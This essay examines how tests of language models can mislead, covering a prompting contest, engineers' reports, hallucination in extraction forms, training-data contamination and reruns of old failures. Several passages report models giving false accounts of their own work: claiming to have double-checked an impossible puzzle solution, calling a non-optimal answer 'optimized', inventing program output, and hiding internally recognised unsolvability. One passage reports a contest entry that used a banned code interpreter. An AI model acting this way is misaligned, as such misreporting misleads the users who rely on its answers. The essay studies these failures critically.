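
This result is better evidence of what GPT-4 can do than the main prize. OpenAI had fixed the snapshot a year before Taelin published his puzzle, so the model can't have learned A::B from its training text or from a later update. With the right prompt, it could have followed these rules throughout that year. Its reliability is less certain, because 11 out of 12 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 99.8%.

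The same techniques often failed on weaker models. choltha tried repeatedly with Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus, which solved some problems but made too many mistakes to reach 10 out of 12. Another user, mateon1, spent ten minutes on a prompt that imitated a computer terminal running a program, but two versions of Mixtral, an open model, responded with illegal moves, such as rewriting A# A#, in which no # signs face each other. But Gemini 1.5 Pro did well when choltha tested it with a slightly modified version of aniemerg's prompt. Even a good prompt evidently works only on a model that can carry it out, though different wording might have worked better for Sonnet or Mixtral.

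The other failures in the contest thread had varied causes. With one entry, the model solved 8 of 12 problems, got one wrong, and reached its 4,096-token limit before finishing the other three. Another contestant reported success with GPT-4 in ChatGPT, but on a string that needed no rewriting, so copying the question was enough. On a harder problem, ChatGPT appeared to use its code interpreter, which the rules banned.

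### What a prize can and can't test

Before the winning entry, A::B looked close to a reliable failure. Contestants had tried fresh problems, several serious prompts and the best models available, and had got about one answer in ten right. An expert could have honestly reported that GPTs failed "despite good prompting", but a crowd competing for money proved that wrong in two days. Few published failures have been tested with nearly that much effort, so a report that a model failed under three or four prompts is weak evidence that no better prompt exists.

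A::B suited a prize because, unlike most tasks people give a model, it let a program generate endless problems and mark the answers. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes a harder contest, in which people had to get Claude Opus 4.6 to correct mistakes in Ancient Greek accents without being told what was wrong. Nobody succeeded for some time. Many more people tried after the organiser offered $100 and a Greek textbook. We therefore learn little from an unclaimed prize unless many people seriously tried to win it.

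Contests can also produce lucky winners. A prompt that solves 80% of problems has about a 5% chance of getting at least 45 out of 50, so if contestants submit 20 such prompts, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. On the second contest's test of 12 problems, a single such prompt would pass 56% of the time. Luck could therefore decide who gets the money, but the claim that GPTs will never solve the puzzle would still be wrong, because a prompt that works 80% of the time is enough to refute it.

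A fairer objection is that the contestants did some of the reasoning for the model. They worked out a procedure, wrote examples and found a notation that prevented mistakes, so the model only had to follow their instructions. The result still counts against Taelin's statement that GPTs have no reasoning ability outside their training data, since the model had to apply unfamiliar rules correctly to new strings. But it doesn't show that the model could have devised the procedure, and someone who pasted in the original prompt would still have been wise to check the answer.

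### Would longer problems still fail?

Taelin accepted that someone might win but denied that a win would settle the matter. He wrote that he had chosen 12 tokens to give contestants a chance, and that "no GPT will ever tackle 20-token instances" without a code interpreter. A 20-token problem takes at most 100 steps, and he thought a dedicated person could complete them with almost no errors.

Taelin's figure for the number of steps is right. Every step removes at least one pair in which a token with its # behind is anywhere to the left of a token with its # in front. Ten tokens of each kind can form at most 100 such pairs, so a 20-token problem takes at most 100 steps. A 12-token problem, with six of each, takes at most 36. But most problems take far fewer steps. Taelin put the average for 12 tokens at six, and by a rough calculation the average for 20 tokens is about twice that.

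If a model solves 90% of 12-token problems and its errors are independent, it must get about 98.3% of steps right. Typical 20-token problems take twice as many steps, so it would solve about 81% of them, but only 17% of those that take 100 steps. On these assumptions, Taelin was right about the hardest problems but wrong about 20-token problems in general. These estimates may be too high, since GPT-4's accuracy at multiplication fell faster with length than such a calculation predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that a model's accuracy per step doesn't stay constant over a long task, though it notes that models may correct their mistakes.

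The same arithmetic shows why "ever" was a risky word. A model that got 99.9% of steps right would still solve about 90% of the 100-step problems. The theorems about written working don't rule this out, because A::B needs only a polynomial number of steps, at most a quarter of the square of the string's length. The known limits on transformers that answer without any working don't exclude the puzzle either, because the bracket shortcut requires only counting and comparing, which constant-depth circuits can do.

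The Manifold question set a stricter test than Taelin's. GPT-5 would have to solve problems of at least 20 tokens consistently, without tools, and from his original prompt alone. Traders at one point put the chance at 78%, which suggests that few of them believed in a permanent barrier. Some commenters still thought that using only the original prompt would be much harder than the contest.

### Hard theorems

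Taelin cared about A::B mainly because he thought it implied that GPTs would never manage "long symbolic manipulations and, thus, long reasoning processes". He believed these were necessary for learning new concepts and proving hard theorems, which can take years of continuous work. He thought other kinds of AI might succeed, but not transformers of any size.

The Riemann hypothesis was an obvious example of such a theorem. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly one half. If true, this would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. At a Harvard workshop in October 2024, six months after the contest, the number theorist Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's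 *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*.

AI was solving research problems well before that one. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that when a team at Anthropic asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, it quickly gave up and turned to a related question. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros have a real part of one half, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. According to the article, there is no apparent way to extend such methods to the full hypothesis.

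On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude had earlier given up on the problem, and anyone who took that as evidence that AI couldn't prove the hypothesis would have repeated Taelin's mistake with a much harder problem.

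Alpöge guided the approach, so one could argue that a person supplied the ideas, as the contestants had for A::B. But he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The objection applies less to another result from that autumn. In *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic presented an algorithm that solves a logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time, which computer scientists had long assumed was impossible. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

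These results refute Taelin's prediction about hard theorems if the models are GPTs in his sense. He treated Claude 3 Opus as a GPT when he recommended it to contestants. The known differences between the 2024 and 2026 models are a simpler explanation for the results than a new architecture, though Anthropic publishes too little about the design of its later models to rule one out.

Reasoning models write out long working by default, while the contestants needed thousands of tokens of examples to get it from Claude 3 Opus. Much of this change comes from training, in which developers now give models large numbers of problems that a program can mark and reward correct answers. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), which describes a library that generates such puzzles at any level of difficulty, reports that training on them also raised scores on separate mathematics tests. Lack of practice caused some of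 the weakness at long symbolic work that Taelin had thought was fixed by the transformer's architecture.

Checking matters even more in a long proof. If someone wrote 17 million lines with one error per 10,000, the result would contain about 1,700 errors and prove nothing. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the author can repair it and continue. Taelin had argued that connecting a GPT to a calculation service such as Wolfram Alpha wouldn't help with new problems, because the service contains only solutions that people have already designed. That argument doesn't apply to Lean, which held no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to look up.

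A narrower version of his claim has held up better. *LEAD* (March 2026) found that models still lost accuracy rapidly over long runs of easy steps. Splitting the work into separate small steps did more to make it reliable than shortening the text the model had to read. Taelin's contest required a single reply, which ruled out splitting the work across separate requests. Petty and colleagues (2026) found that as problems got harder, models did less computation and moved from carrying out a suitable procedure to guessing, which a user who reads only the final answer would not notice.

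A code interpreter avoids both weaknesses on a puzzle like A::B, at almost no cost. Marc Brooker (2025), who builds software systems, argues for this approach using a two-line program that counts the letter "r" in a word. He writes that a better language model could do the counting itself, but at about a million times the cost per word.

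## Reports from software engineers at work

Unlike Taelin, who designed a puzzle to make language models fail, programmers who used GPT-4 in their jobs found its limits when it failed at something they needed. One of them was Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis. In January 2024 he wrote on his blog, antirez, about his past year of programming with language models.

### The work Sanfilippo gave to GPT-4

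Sanfilippo used GPT-4 mainly for jobs that bored him or lay outside his expertise. It wrote code to rearrange the data for a neural network he had built with PyTorch, a library he didn't feel like studying. ChatGPT also helped him write a Bluetooth program in Objective-C, a language he hadn't used for ten years. He could have written it alone, but he said he wouldn't have bothered. When he wanted to run an image-recognition network with little documentation, ChatGPT guessed from the names of its inputs and outputs what they meant. It worked out the details after he pasted in the numbers the network produced for a test image.

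Sanfilippo let GPT-4 write disposable programs by itself. One read a file of bookings for his Airbnb apartments and calculated the average nightly price for each month. It worked on the first try. GPT-4 must have trained on similar programs, but he thought it had almost certainly never seen one that grouped a file in this format this way, so it can't have just recalled the answer.

He wrote that he turned to a model when he needed to know something quickly "that *I can verify*". He checked the PyTorch code, for example, by running it and looking at the dimensions of the result. This rule limits the harm a mistake can do, but it doesn't predict mistakes. To predict them he relied on experience, which had taught him that GPT-4 almost never gave an acceptable answer in system programming, the low-level work in C at which he is an expert. He thought such work needed subtle reasoning, and used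 GPT-4 there only as a more convenient form of documentation.

### A Bloom filter with too few hash functions

One of his examples was a Bloom filter, which records the strings a program has seen in much less memory than a full list would take. It consists of a row of *m* bits, all 0 at the start, and *k* hash functions, each of which turns any string into a position in the row. To add a string, the program sets the bits at its *k* positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks the same positions. If any of them holds a 0, the string is definitely new. If they all hold a 1, the program has probably seen it, but other strings may have set those bits. After *n* strings, the rate of such false positives is about

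(1 − e<sup>−*kn*/*m*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>

Sanfilippo asked for a filter that would hold 100,000 strings with at most 5% false positives. GPT-4 used the right formulas for the length of the row, about 623,500 bits, and for the number of hash functions, which its code rounds down to four. But it wrote only two hash functions, with a comment about adding more if needed. Four would give almost exactly 5% false positives, but two give about 7.5%, which is over the limit Sanfilippo set.

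A better design uses a single function that produces as many unrelated positions as the filter needs. When Sanfilippo asked for one directly, GPT-4 wrote a function that takes an ID number along with the string. For each character, it multiplies a running total by 33, then adds the character's code and the ID. He found this much more acceptable. GPT-4 could write such a function when asked for it alone, but the first prompt, which asked for the whole filter, had not elicited that ability.

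The new function has a flaw that Sanfilippo didn't mention. For strings of the same length, the ID always adds the same amount to the hash, whatever the characters are. In a two-character string, for example, it adds 33 × ID for the first character and 1 × ID for the second. Two strings of the same length that share one position will therefore often share all of them, which defeats the purpose of having several. If all 100,000 strings had the same short length, at least 15% of lookups for new strings would give false positives, which is worse than with the original two functions. Sanfilippo noticed this problem in an answer from Mixtral, which added the ID only once, at the end, so the flaw also affected strings of different lengths. Even an expert who checks the code can miss a mistake in a function that looks reasonable.

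GPT-4 did worse at explaining a file format that stores each weight of a neural network in six bits, with four bits in one array and two in another. The decoding code fit in the prompt, but GPT-4 struggled to describe which bits belonged to which weight. When Sanfilippo asked it to show this in code, its function used the wrong positions and mishandled negative numbers. He had already worked out the format with pen and paper. He bet that models would manage such tasks within months.

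### Kantzer's invented bakeries

Sanfilippo could check each answer before using it, but a company that runs documents through a model automatically often can't. In *Lessons after a half-billion GPT tokens*, Kantzer (2024) described building a product that processes documents this way at Truss, a startup where he was chief technology officer. He estimated that it had used just over 500 million tokens, or about 750,000 pages of text, with GPT-4 doing 85% of the work and GPT-3.5 the rest. Most requests asked the model to extract something from a document and return it as JSON, a format of named fields that other software can read.

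One of his most error-prone instructions was "Return an empty output if you don't find anything". GPT often made something up instead. The instruction also made it return a blank too often. For a time, a bug sent some prompts without a document, and GPT made up companies such as Sunshine Bakery, Golden Grain Bakery and Bliss Bakery.

The instruction is harder than it looks because the model must decide whether the text mentions a company and, if so, identify it. Kantzer's typical prompt also introduced the text as a statement about a company, which suggests that there is one to find. More forceful wording might produce more blanks, but if the model is no better at recognizing when a company is missing, some of those blanks will replace correct answers.

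The problem is worse when matches are rare. Another of Kantzer's features checked each document against about 50 categories and generated tasks for those that applied, perhaps 20%. If GPT invented a task for only 5% of the 40 categories that didn't apply, the average document would have two invented tasks, and 87% of documents would have at least one. Kantzer used semantic search to pick the relevant passages for each category, but the search always returned something, and he gave up on the method because GPT too often turned irrelevant passages into tasks.

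Kantzer could easily handle the missing documents by having his software send no prompt when there was no text. When a document had text but no answer, he still needed GPT to detect that. Two readers suggested first asking whether the text mentions a company at all. Another proposed adding a fake company, "Waldo Bakery", so there would always be something to find, and then deleting it from the results. Kantzer didn't report trying either suggestion.

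One of Kantzer's prompts listed the 50 US states with an ID number for each and asked which state a document concerned. He estimated that GPT gave the right number more than 98% of the time, but it often confused states beginning with M. It also returned the state's full name, which he hadn't asked for, and the name was correct, so he stopped asking for the number and had his own program look up the name. He also found that GPT rarely listed more than ten items. When he wanted 15, he got them perhaps 15% of the time, although ten items took up only 700 to 800 of the 4,000 tokens it could write. Asking for one item at a time would have avoided this limit, but he thought it made the system too complicated.

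Kantzer wrote that when the document did contain the answer, "hallucination basically doesn't happen." He based this on use, and admitted in the comments that his company hadn't had time to evaluate anything systematically. It had chosen GPT-4 as the best model available so that, when a prompt failed, the team could change its approach without wondering whether another model would have worked.

### Do models decline when there is no answer?

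*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 20 models abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, on over 35,000 questions that have none. In one example, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs. Larger Llama models abstained hardly any more often than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. They often made up the missing information, sometimes after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could internally recognise a problem as unsolvable without saying so in their answer.

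Those studies allowed ordinary prose, which has room for "I don't know". Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how models answer when they have to fill in a form, as Kantzer's did. He gave 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but none of the text of the replies, and asked how people had reacted. Any claim about their opinions had to be an invention. He asked for the answer in prose, in a JSON form whose fields allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and in a form that required an answer in every field. These are the rates of invention for some of the models:

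| Model | Prose | Form that allows a blank | Form that requires an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Haiku's zero came from refusing to fill in the form, and a refusal would crash most software that expected JSON. Opus refused 39 times out of 53.

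Usman concluded that forms cause models to invent answers. GPT-5.5's results fit that conclusion, because it almost never invented a reaction in prose. But eight of the nine open models invented one at least 82% of the time in prose too, so the form can't be the main cause of their errors. The last column is also a harsh test, because a model that had to choose between "positive", "negative" and "mixed" could avoid inventing an answer only by breaking the format. Kantzer's prompt did allow a blank, so the middle column is closest to his case. In that column, GPT-5.5 and Opus did well, but all nine open models invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials.

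The type of field also mattered. In a second test, Usman gave models the record of a customer's phone call without a transcript. One required field asked for the customer's mood from a set of choices, and GPT-5.5 filled it in in all 20 trials, often with "frustrated". In the field for a quotation from the customer, it wrote that none was available. When the record included the transcript, GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly. Without a transcript, Opus refused to fill in the form but returned a short JSON message with the status "insufficient_data", which software could at least recognise.

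Requiring more items doesn't look like a safe way to fix Kantzer's short lists either. *Padding to k* (2026) found that open models pad lists when the form sets a minimum number of items. The paper also cites two audits in which most of the wrong items extracted were real text from the document. That supports Kantzer's claim that models seldom invent things when there is something to extract, though the items may still be irrelevant.

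His readers' idea of asking first whether there is anything to find also has some support. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. The models invented answers 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, and 16.2% when asked whether it existed. But the models that most often declined to answer about imaginary concepts also tended to decline more on real ones, much as Kantzer's prompt produced both inventions and unnecessary blanks.

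### Contest problems by date

Sanfilippo thought that most programming consists of writing the same things in slightly different forms, which suits a model trained on a huge amount of code. Programming contest problems can help test how far GPT-4 depended on having seen the answer, because some appeared before its September 2021 training cut-off and others after. In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved all ten easy problems he tried from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones.

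AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports a finer comparison, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Given only the title of an old problem, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. It had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link, although that doesn't prove it had memorised the solution.

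Horace He's result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-4's ten successes had fallen at random among the 20 problems, all ten would have been on the old ones about once in 185,000 tries. But recent problems might be harder than old ones with the same difficulty rating, because the ratings reflect how human contestants do, and contestants may have improved over the years. AI Snake Oil's comparison of problems from early and mid-September largely avoids this objection, since contestants can't have improved much in a week, but AI Snake Oil didn't say how many problems it used.

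Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested the March snapshot of GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before its training cut-off and 1,378 from after it. They recorded the fraction of each problem's tests that GPT-4's program passed, and how often the problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among problems from before the cut-off, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, even after allowing for difficulty, but there was no measurable link among later problems. If the later problems were simply harder, GPT-4 would do worse on them, but the link should remain.

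This is good evidence that exposure to the problems helped GPT-4, but not that it explains the whole gap. Each unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub mentions raised the odds of passing a test by only 4.5%. For any commonly used base of logarithm, a problem with 100 times as many mentions would have odds at most about a third higher, far too little to turn zero out of ten into ten out of ten. A count of mentions is a crude measure of what GPT-4 saw in training, so the true effect may be larger. Roberts and colleagues also allowed that some other factor may have changed over time, and the inputs in the problems' tests did become longer.

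Other results suggest that difficulty alone doesn't explain GPT-4's failures. HackerNoon's *Testing LLMs on Solving Leetcode Problems* reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus and two Gemini models could solve even the hardest problems that were probably in their training data, but struggled with much simpler new ones. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) describes a "cliff like decline" in GPT-4's performance on Codeforces problems released after September 2021.

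GPT-4 could nevertheless solve some new problems. In *GPT-4 Rating*, a Codeforces user described entering programs written by a GPT model in nine live contests, using GPT-4 for the last six. The user gave no hints about the solution, but asked for four or five attempts per problem, suggested general methods and passed on error messages. Six programs passed, and nine more got through the first tests but then ran too slowly. The account's rating peaked at 797, about twice the 392 that OpenAI had reported.

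Old training data had a less abrupt effect in ordinary programming. Guo (2023), in *Real-Real-World Programming with ChatGPT*, used GPT-4 to build a Chrome extension that would play a Taylor Swift song from the same year as the research paper he was reading. GPT-4 wrote the settings file in an old format that Chrome no longer accepted. When Guo gave it the error message, it produced the new format and even described it as current, but later it went back to the old one. Guo suspected that the old format was more common in its training data. GPT-4 could produce the format he needed, but a beginner wouldn't have known to ask for it.

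### Turning a failure into a test

Most of these engineers noticed a failure, changed the request and tried again. In error analysis, an engineer does this systematically. They collect failures from real use, sort them by type, change one thing to address the most common or serious type, and rerun the saved cases to see whether the change helped.

In *A Simple Example for Limits on LLM Prompting Complexity*, Mario Schlosser, a co-founder of the health insurer Oscar, describes a GPT-4 prompt that failed unpredictably. It asked the model to sort comments from Oscar's members by topic and show which comments belonged to each. His team replaced the comments with about 280 objects of obvious colours, such as spinach and radishes, so that anyone could check the answers. GPT-4 named the colours well in lists of 69, 139, 208 and 278 objects. When the team also asked it to group the objects by colour,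 with the most common colour first, it almost never got the order entirely right and became much worse at naming the colours.

The format probably caused part of the trouble. GPT-4 had to know the most common colour in the whole list before it could write the first line, but the prompt allowed it to write only the finished list. One remedy is to have GPT-4 name the colours and let a short program sort them, just as Kantzer's program looked up the states. Schlosser's new prompt added both grouping and ranking, so his test can't separate their effects. The test also showed why a single rerun isn't enough. In one series, GPT-4 got stuck repeating itself on the lists of 139 and 208 objects, then did well on the full list, which began with the same objects in the same order.

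For Kantzer's problem, the routine would need saved documents that contain a company as well as documents that don't. Otherwise, if the set held only cases where the model had invented a company, a prompt that always returned a blank would score well. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction from business documents, gives credit for a correct blank and marks down both inventions and omissions. Suppose a new prompt fixes 12 of 200 saved cases and breaks two. Accuracy rises by only five points, but if the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. As in Taelin's contest, a prompt can also pass by luck, so it helps to hold back some cases for a final check.

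Reports like these have the advantage of coming from real work. Nobody chose Kantzer's documents to make GPT-4 fail, and rare errors had many chances to appear in half a billion tokens. But he published no count of requests or failures, and outsiders can't rerun his cases because the data belongs to his company. He also didn't process the same documents a second way for comparison, so his advice to give fewer instructions may suit only his product. One of his readers had also found that fewer instructions worked better, while another got better results by adding a system prompt, which Kantzer didn't use. Engineers also have good reason to move on once a workaround succeeds, which leaves the cause of the failure uncertain.

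### What persists in the coding agents of 2026

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. In January 2026, Sanfilippo reversed his verdict on system programming, writing on his blog, antirez, that it was "particularly apt" for AI. He reported that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had written a 700-line C library for running a type of language model in about five minutes. The library produced the same output as PyTorch and was nearly as fast. Claude Code also reproduced his recent changes to part of Redis in about 20 minutes, working from his design document, and tracked down intermittent failures in Redis's tests by running them repeatedly and inspecting the results. Guo had needed to copy error messages into a chat window for the model to correct its code.

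In July 2026 he reported on the blog antirez that AI had written all the code for his software to run two large language models. GPT-4 had failed to handle the file format used by this kind of program. He compared the results with other people's versions and found that theirs sometimes contained more errors. But he had needed to understand the design himself. He thinks models write individual pieces of code very well but are still worse at "big ideas", though they are improving. GPT-4's Bloom filter had a similar weakness. Its formulas and hash functions were sensible, but the overall design wasn't good.

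Agents can still lose track during long tasks. In a comment that Simon Willison (2026) reposted, Sanfilippo said that one large project became possible only after he told Claude Opus to keep a file of notes on what it had done and discovered. The agent had to reread the file whenever its software condensed the earlier conversation to save space.

At least some newer models also still fill in fields they should leave blank. Usman tested GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents, but his tasks involved no code. He expects the same behaviour in code reviews and incident reports, where a required field might be for the cause of a crash that nobody has explained yet, but he hasn't tested them.

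## Old failures tried on newer models

Engineers rerun a saved failure to see whether a new prompt fixes it. Critics and defenders of language models also rerun old failures, to see whether a newer model answers correctly. A correct answer may mean that the newer model is more capable, but it may also be luck, or the developer may have trained the model on the published question.

The longest-running case began with GPT-3. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, whose failed questions Summers-Stay had retried, wrote about its lack of common sense in MIT Technology Review in August 2020. They had given GPT-3 about 80 short passages to continue, nearly all at two different settings, for a total of 157 test runs. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. In one passage, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice and can't smell it because you have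 a bad cold, and GPT-3 continued the story by having you drink it and die.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, put six of the published failures to a newer version of GPT-3. He judged that it got four right, one half right and one wrong. It also got between five and seven right out of nine older examples that Marcus had used against GPT-2. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by running their whole set again:

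| Year | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They found the newer answers less bizarre but, under strict marking, little better. With so few runs, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. Some answers got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but now gave five.

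Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. As with Arkoudas's problems, retesting only failures can make even an unchanged model look better. A model with a 50% chance of passing each example will pass at least four of six old failures about a third of the time. When Davis and Marcus reran Alexander's six examples, they counted three successes instead of four. This time GPT-3 said that the grape juice would spoil the taste, which they marked as flawed.

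Some of the failures also depended on the wording. One of the GPT-2 examples describes leaving keys in a pub and going home, and ends "My keys are now". GPT-3 continued "in my purse", which is a natural way to finish a story about lost keys. When Alexander asked directly where keys left on a table in a bar would be, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar.

### Alexander's bet

Alexander saw a cycle in these exchanges. A new model impresses people, and a critic finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander concluded that the failures were poor evidence that such models lacked some essential ingredient, because the next model usually corrected them within a year or two.

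Alexander cautioned that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, since someone could fix an obvious fault in ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, without making it intelligent. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that Alexander's argument was true as far as it went. Alexander declined a bet on whether critics would find more problems, writing in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that he agreed they would find many. By 2025 Marcus was making a similar case against reasoning models in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, using puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs.

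Alexander did make a bet about image generation. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, often combined the parts of a scene wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of the fox the astronaut was holding. A reader called Vitor thought fixing this would take something close to human-level intelligence. He and Alexander bet $100 on whether an image model could draw at least three of five such scenes by June 2025. The model would make ten pictures of each scene, and the scene would count if at least one picture was correct in every detail.

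*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) describes how Alexander won a bet that AI image models would learn to draw five scenes correctly. He claimed victory after three months, but independent graders credited Google's Imagen with only one of the five, partly because a basketball that should have been red looked orange. In January 2024 they credited DALL-E 3 with two. On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, drew all five, and Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed the win. GPT-4o still failed a harder prompt with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

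The result refutes the prediction that models of this kind would need a new approach to draw such scenes. But a model didn't have to be dependable to win the bet. One that drew each scene correctly only one time in five would have had about a 99% chance of winning, because it had ten tries at each. GPT-4o did much better than the bet required, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try.

### Did the developers train on the examples?

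Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, a reader gave it all 15 text examples from Alexander's post, and it got every one right. Another reader objected that everyone at OpenAI knew about Marcus's questions and that the company had probably put them in the training data. Marcus himself had advised against testing models with the exact wording of well-known examples.

This contamination could happen in two ways. OpenAI could have written correct answers to the questions and trained GPT-4 on them, which would help. Or the questions could have been in ordinary web pages in GPT-4's training data. Training on those pages is less clearly helpful, because pages mocking GPT-3's answers mostly contain the wrong answers. Marcus and Davis did explain some of the right answers in 2020, such as turning a table on its side to get it through a doorway. Alexander's post, which printed GPT-3's correct answers,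 appeared nine months after GPT-4's training cut-off.

Testers can get round the problem by writing new variants. Alexander had checked each of his GPT-2 examples against a similar one of his own, and concluded that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's examples by hand. The reader who tested GPT-4 rephrased a couple of the examples and found that it did just as well. These checks are only weak evidence against simple memorisation, because Alexander didn't print his variants and two rephrased questions can't establish much about the other 13. That gap matters because models often solved the famous versions of riddles and river-crossing puzzles but failed the altered versions that Newman and others used.

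A model that passes fresh variants of a problem can do that type of task, but it may still fail at types its developers never thought of, which was Kaj Sotala's worry. For example, a model trained on hundreds of problems about objects left in various places might answer every new problem of that type and be no better at anything else.

### A sliding puzzle with 15 moves

Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) collects simple tasks that early-2025 models got wrong. One was a sliding puzzle with six named tiles and three empty squares. A tile can move up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the solver must find the smallest number of moves.

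```
Start                      Target
Sun    Leaf    .           Snake  Star   Flower
Bell   Snake   Star        .      Sun    .
.      Flower  .           Leaf   .      Bell
```

Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking gave a solution in which Snake vanished and then reappeared, and wrote in its reasoning that it had double-checked the answer. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a tile diagonally at some point. GPT-4.5 described its 30-move solution as "carefully reasoned and optimized", but an online solver found one with 15 moves.

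A commenter pointed out an easy way to see that 15 is the minimum. Count how many squares each tile is from its target, along rows and columns:

| Tile | Sun | Leaf | Bell | Snake | Star | Flower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Each move brings one tile at most one square closer to its goal, so no solution can take fewer than 15 moves. This one takes 15: Bell down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up, Flower up, Bell right twice, Leaf down twice, Leaf left, Sun right, Sun down, Star left, Flower up, Snake up.

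The same count is enough to rule out GPT-4.5's 30-move solution. Each legal move changes the total distance by exactly one, so the total alternates between odd and even. Getting from 15 to 0 therefore takes an odd number of moves, so GPT-4.5 must have made an illegal move or miscounted.

Sotala then changed the order of his questions, first asking Claude how it would solve such puzzles in general. Claude described a suitable algorithm. When he gave it the same starting and target positions in his next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move answer. The tiles have only 60,480 possible arrangements, which a computer can search almost instantly.

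Claude's first answer therefore failed because the prompt didn't draw out an ability the model had, as with GPT-4 and the goat. Sotala thought it was common for a model to be able to state the best way to solve a problem but not use it unless someone first asked about the method.

Readers who tried the puzzle on other models reported that o1 and o3 solved it by writing a search program, and that o4-mini-high gave the right number and, when asked, a valid list of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose the right algorithm, but it only described the program and then presented 23 moves as its output. GPT-4 had similarly made up the output of its program for Arkoudas. One reader suspected that o4-mini-high had used code and wondered whether that should count. Sotala replied that anything that gave the right result counted as a success.

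### Coaching, noughts and crosses, and fiction

Sotala had also tried to use models as coaches. He told them to keep each reply to one paragraph and ask one question at a time, but Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 and every version of GPT up to GPT-4o often asked several. A more forceful prompt, which told the model to stop after its first question mark, didn't fix this in GPT. GPT-4.5 seemed to obey in one brief test. A developer could enforce the rule with software that cuts off each reply after the first question mark, but the model might still put the wrong question first.

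The list also includes another person's games of noughts and crosses against o1. The player beat o1 repeatedly with the same trick, a fork that threatens two lines at once. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning. The games were all in one chat, so o1's earlier losses were part of the prompt. A reader later reported that GPT-5 without extended reasoning still lost the same way, while the reasoning version blocked the fork and won. The reasoning version also beat the reader on a three-dimensional 4 × 4 × 4 board, a much less familiar game, although it moved first and the reader admitted playing imperfectly.

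Newer models didn't always do better. In one reader's chess games, o4-mini-high allowed checkmate within six moves and o3 after 16, while the older GPT-4o played 24 fairly good moves before it lost track of the pieces. Each model played about one game, so the difference could easily be chance.

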